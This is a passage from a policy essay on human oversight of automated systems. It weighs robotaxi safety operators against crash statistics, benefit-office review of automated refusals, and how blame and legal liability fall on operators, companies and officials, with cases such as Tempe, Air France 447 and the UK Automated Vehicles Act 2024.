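The safer the software, the harder it is for operators to offset the added harm from miles that go back to human drivers. At Waymo's rate, even perfect operators could not offset that harm if more than 19% of the miles went back. If the automated car is more dangerous than a human driver, as in the last row, the rule makes the roads safer even when the operator does nothing, because it reduces the car's use.

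Preventing 64% of crashes would be very difficult. Waymo's car was stationary in 28 of its 64 driverless crashes in the Institute's study, and an operator can hardly avoid being hit from behind at a red light. Waymo's car was definitely or possibly the main contributor in only ten crashes. An operator who prevented all ten would have reduced the total by 16%. The study's count included crashes of every severity, so the share could be different for crashes with injuries.

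The study does contain a hint that operators help. Across all companies, the automated car was definitely or possibly the main contributor in 4 of 53 crashes (8%) with an operator aboard, compared with 19 of 105 (18%) without one. We would expect this difference if operators were catching some of the software's mistakes, but the companies tested in different places, and the difference could be due to chance. Researchers could settle the question if companies reported how many miles they drive with an operator aboard, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

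The 64% is also a net figure. Operators sometimes take over when they shouldn't, so any crashes they cause would count against those they prevent, just as false overrides in a benefits office count against correct ones. And an operator in a car that would otherwise be empty is one more person who can get hurt.

The calculation overstates the crashes the rule would add if passengers don't replace every mile by driving. Some will take the train or stay home, and private cars don't drive around empty between passengers. If people drove only 20 million of the 30 million miles, the rule would add 16 crashes, and the operators would need to prevent 29% of the remaining crashes to offset them. But if the robotaxis had mostly carried people home from bars, the replacement drivers could be much worse than average. At a human rate of 4.0, the rule would add 96 crashes, more than the operators could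 prevent.

The case against requiring a person aboard applies less to other forms of oversight. A stop control for passengers or a small remote team adds little to the fare, so few people will drive themselves instead, and even a modest safety benefit would justify the requirement. A modest benefit would also justify safety drivers during early testing, when the cars cover few miles and nobody yet knows how safe they are.

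### Risks that an average hides

Crashes can fall overall without everyone becoming safer. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so riding in a robotaxi may reduce a careful, sober driver's risk by much less than the average reduction. Cyclists and pedestrians face the risk from robotaxis without having chosen to ride in one. Regulators should therefore look at their crashes separately and not treat a drop in minor collisions as making up for more injured cyclists. Waymo's figures so far are good for both groups, but a company could have a good average even if its figures for cyclists were worse.

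Software faults also differ from human mistakes because every car in a fleet can have the same one. In November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). One concerned 11 incidents in which cars drove into closed freeway lanes, without causing a collision or injury. The other followed a crash in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but when passing traffic hid the officer from view, it moved forward and hit another vehicle.

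A person aboard would probably have remembered the officer, and could have kept the car out of a closed lane. But a fault has to be severe to cancel the automated cars' average safety advantage. In the example with 100 million miles, they have 120 fewer crashes a year than human drivers would. Suppose a bad update made their crash rate ten times as high for two weeks before the company withdrew it. At about 2 million miles a week, this would cause roughly 29 extra crashes, about a quarter of the number avoided in a year.

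Regulators can limit this danger without putting an operator in every car. They can require companies to try each update on a few vehicles first, and keep the cars off roads where they have driven badly, as California has done with freeways. They could also let a company return to those roads with safety operators until it shows that the fault is fixed. An operator is more useful there than on streets where the software has a long record, though someone who has watched it drive for hours may still react too late.

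Public trust is a better argument for a wider requirement. RAND itself warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and Kalra thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between just better than the average driver and nearly perfect. In the example, a ban would lead to 120 more crashes a year, or 360 over three years. A rule that removed a 10% annual chance of a three-year ban would therefore be worth having even if it added up to 36 crashes a year.

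Having a person aboard might not prevent a backlash. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, that reduced public confidence and ended driverless programmes. The Uber car had a safety operator, and people may trust operators less after learning that this one was watching television.

Attitudes may also be changing. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, head of the association that had criticised RAND's analysis, complained that people expected automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the human record. But David Harkey, the Insurance Institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Better reporting might build more trust than requiring an operator in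 the front seat.

### Delay and error in benefits

Requiring a person can also do harm in a benefits office, because eligible claimants have to wait for a review. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, a caseworker needed about six weeks to review the 300 that the software did not approve. Careful review gave benefits to 40 eligible people whom the software alone would have refused, after an average wait of three weeks. If the benefit lasts 26 weeks, each of them could have lost up to 26 weeks of income under the software alone, unless they appealed.

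Reviewing the 700 approvals as well would take the caseworker another 14 weeks. If all the files were in one queue, the average wait would be ten weeks, and 665 eligible people who could have been paid the same day would have to wait. The caseworker could catch at most 35 mistaken approvals. This is the closest parallel to putting an operator in a safe car, because the person mostly interferes with a system that was already working.

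A fast decision only helps if it is right. An agency that measures how quickly it decides claims will look better if its software refuses eligible people in a day. It should instead measure how long eligible people wait to be paid, including those it first refused. Someone whose claim the software refuses in a day, and who wins a review two months later, has waited longer than someone whose caseworker took six weeks to approve the claim.

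## Who is held responsible when a person was overseeing

Even if a human overseer prevents few mistakes, people harmed by a mistake have somebody to question, and perhaps to sue or prosecute. Many people want a human involved for this reason, since software can't be fired or held to account by a bereaved family. When a caseworker's name is on a refusal, the caseworker has a reason to read the file properly, and the claimant knows whom to ring.

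The argument assumes that the person held responsible for the outcome could have changed it. If a caseworker has five minutes per file and sees only the software's figures, punishing them for a wrong refusal will not make the next decision more accurate. Punishment may even make review worse. In Poland's job centres, clerks who feared trouble with supervisors tended to leave the computer's answer unchanged.

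### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps because they mistakenly thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe, but headlines blamed human error.

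Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the aircraft's nose when the correct response was to lower it. Airbus already knew about the icing and had started replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is at fault under those standards.

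Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Blame can move from the operator to the companies, as it did in court almost 17 years after the Flight 447 crash. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both said they would appeal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court found the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training.

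Some operators are not blamed even at first. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer fault. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects operators to be blamed most just after a dramatic accident, before anyone has examined the system's design. She accepts that humans can reasonably be held accountable, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

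### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

Within days of the 2018 crash in Tempe, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety operator might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if the operator completes the probation.

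The prosecutor told the judge that the operator had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defence replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by removing the second employee from the car. It also said the operator had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, while the television show played on a personal phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, Uber bears more of the blame for the distraction, but because of the plea no jury decided the question.

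Uber withdrew its self-driving cars from Arizona, and the governor barred it from testing there. Uber also settled with relatives of the woman who died. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* when they write that the law did not hold the company accountable in any way. But nobody who decided to cut the crew or delay the emergency braking faced a criminal charge. The operator's conviction is defensible, since an attentive person would have had some chance of preventing the death, but it is harder to defend convicting only the operator.

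Experiments suggest that the public may also be too lenient towards the machine in such cases. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, participants read about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore do too little to discourage faulty software.

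Peng Liu and Yong Du later found that people blamed automation more than they blamed a human for causing a similar crash. The two findings are compatible because Liu and Du compared crashes with a single culprit. So a company may attract less blame if a person was supposed to be watching, which is close to what Elish feared. But reading a short story is very different from sitting through a trial, and neither study dealt with benefits.

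### The UK: immunity for the person in the driver's seat

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, someone who sits in the driver's seat while an authorised car drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. The immunity can extend to the moments after the user takes over. If the car hands over control while already crossing a red light, the user is protected as long as they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would.

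The user must still be fit and qualified to drive, so a drunk user can be convicted. Users also remain responsible for unpaid tolls and for leaving the car parked illegally. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

The most important exception is that the immunity ends if the car signals the user to take control and the user has not done so by the end of a set period. This resembles the autopilot standard that Elish criticised, because the human is responsible for any failure after the machine gives notice. But the Act softens that standard by obliging the government to set requirements aimed at making the period long enough and ensuring that the car deals safely with a user who doesn't respond. If an offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with this, the user keeps the immunity.

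Users who rely on the immunity generally have to prove that they were in charge at the time and that the period had not run out. Most of the evidence will be in the car's data, so a user may depend on records held by the company that would be blamed instead.

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or other body with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can fine this entity, order it to prevent similar violations or make it compensate other road users. A car with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The self-driving entity is not liable for these penalties if the operator's breach of its duties was the only cause of the violation. That could be hard to establish in a case like the school bus incident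 in Austin, because the car had sent the question to the remote assistant and then acted on the wrong answer.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes some individuals answerable, but they are people at the company rather than in the car. The government may require a company to nominate a consenting person to be responsible for the safety information it provides. If the company gives false information or withholds what it must disclose, the nominated person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. Any senior manager who agreed to the offence is guilty too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

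These offences could cover conduct like Cruise's after its taxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. California regulators acted after claims that Cruise had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise later admitted filing a false report with the federal regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

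The UK immunity would not have protected the operator in Tempe. It covers only authorised cars, and under the Act a car does not count as driving itself if someone is monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. Safety operators in test cars and drivers of level 2 cars therefore get no protection, even though constant monitoring is hard to do well.

The scheme is also untested. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. A consultation on ten draft principles closed in September 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

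### California: traffic notices for companies

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they could not issue a ticket because tickets had to go to a licensed person. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue the company a notice instead. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the manufacturer is the one responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

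After stopping an autonomous vehicle, the officer leaves a notice of noncompliance with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send the notice to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. A company that doesn't may lose its permit, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

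The notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could lose their licence after several violations. The California State Assembly adds that police don't have to send the department a copy, and that it is unclear how they could check whether the company had passed the notice on. The department therefore relies on the company to report its own violations. Having police send the department a copy would be an easy improvement.

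A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a company as large as Waymo's parent, so the notices are probably most useful as evidence for stronger sanctions. The department imposed one such sanction on 11 November, when it banned Waymo's cars from California freeways. The ban followed an earlier restriction and corrections that had not solved the problem, and it will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban gives the people who can change the software a strong reason to do so.

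### Who answers for a benefit refusal

A wrong refusal of benefits can have several authors, and each answers to someone different.

| Who | What they control | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Whether to check and override a particular result | Managers |
| Agency | Staffing, workload and the choice and testing of software | Courts, tribunals, auditors and data protection regulators |
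| Minister | Policy and budget | Parliament and voters |
| Software supplier | How the program processes the facts | The agency, through its contract |

In the UK, a claimant who goes to court does not need to know which caseworker made the decision, because courts have generally treated officials' decisions as the minister's own since a 1943 case called *Carltona*. The Social Security Act 1998 also lets a computer make the minister's benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation, so someone is legally answerable even if no one looked at the file.

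The absence of a human decision-maker can hurt the person affected. In *Pintarich*, an Australian case from 2018, a tax official entered details into a system that produced a letter to a taxpayer stating that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a binding decision, because a decision requires a mental process and no official had decided to waive the interest. Australian social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department.

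A named decision-maker is mainly useful as a source of evidence. In the earlier example of the warehouse worker, the caseworker's notes could show whether anyone asked for the final payslip, and if nobody did, the caseworker could explain why. If the records show the caseworker had the file open for only 20 seconds, the claimant can argue the decision was in effect automated and that data protection safeguards apply. The agency pays any arrears, whether or not a caseworker is named.

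Claimants seldom have a contract with the supplier, so usually only the agency can sue over bad software or service. Indiana hired IBM in 2006 to modernise its welfare system, then cancelled the contract after complaints about delays and mistakes. Courts eventually ordered IBM to pay a net $78 million, but the money went to the state, not to the people who had lost benefits.

Senior officials can face consequences too, though often late. In 2024 Australia's Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. It could not sanction those who had left the public service.

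### Responsibility and explanation

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between making an automated decision explainable and making it clear who is responsible. They use a model from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can calculate, in which a machine can pause and send a question to an outside source, in this case a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, so an agency can't increase human involvement on paper by adding questions whose answers the software ignores.

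| Arrangement | What the person can do | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish or stop it | A caseworker can hold back a refusal letter but not change it |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question at the end, which settles the result | A caseworker sees the calculated income and chooses whether to approve the claim |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions along the way | The software asks about each unusual payment, then recalculates |

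When a person and a machine interact closely, each real question between them reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one opaque process is split into several smaller ones. Chiodo and colleagues think the law should encourage this kind of interaction for that reason. But while it is easy to see what the person did when they make one decision at the end, it is harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake the more often the person and the machine exchange information.

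The warehouse worker's claim does not fit this argument well. Suppose the software asks whether the recorded income included a one-off payment, and the caseworker wrongly answers no. The agency can rerun the calculation with the correct answer and find that the worker qualified. The extra question makes the decision easier to explain and shows exactly where it went wrong. Under endpoint action, a crumple zone would form because the caseworker's signature would be easy to find but would hide that the mistake began in the tax record.

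The trade-off is more convincing when software combines many answers into a score. Suppose a disability claim needs 60 points and should score 70, but the claimant, the caseworker and the medical record each contribute a mistake that takes off 10, leaving it with 40. Correcting any one mistake would raise the score only to 50, which is still a refusal, so no single mistake decided the outcome. Even a log that records every step may not show which one person to blame.

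A remote operator who can only request a stop is closest to trivial monitoring. The company's records would show when the operator made the request and what was in the cameras' view, so it should be fairly easy to judge whether the operator acted too late. But in the model, stopping ends the process with no result, while a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash. Under the EU's vehicle rules, the software chooses where to stop, so the operator could be responsible for the timing and the company for the place.

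For cases where nobody can separate the causes of the harm, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos litigation. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled that when several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused the cancer, each should pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma and made each responsible employer liable for the full amount, so that victims would not lose part of their compensation when a former employer had gone out of business. Parliament's approach would also suit someone injured by a robotaxi. The victim could claim the full amount from the company that ran the car, which could then recover a share from whoever supplied the software or the remote staff.
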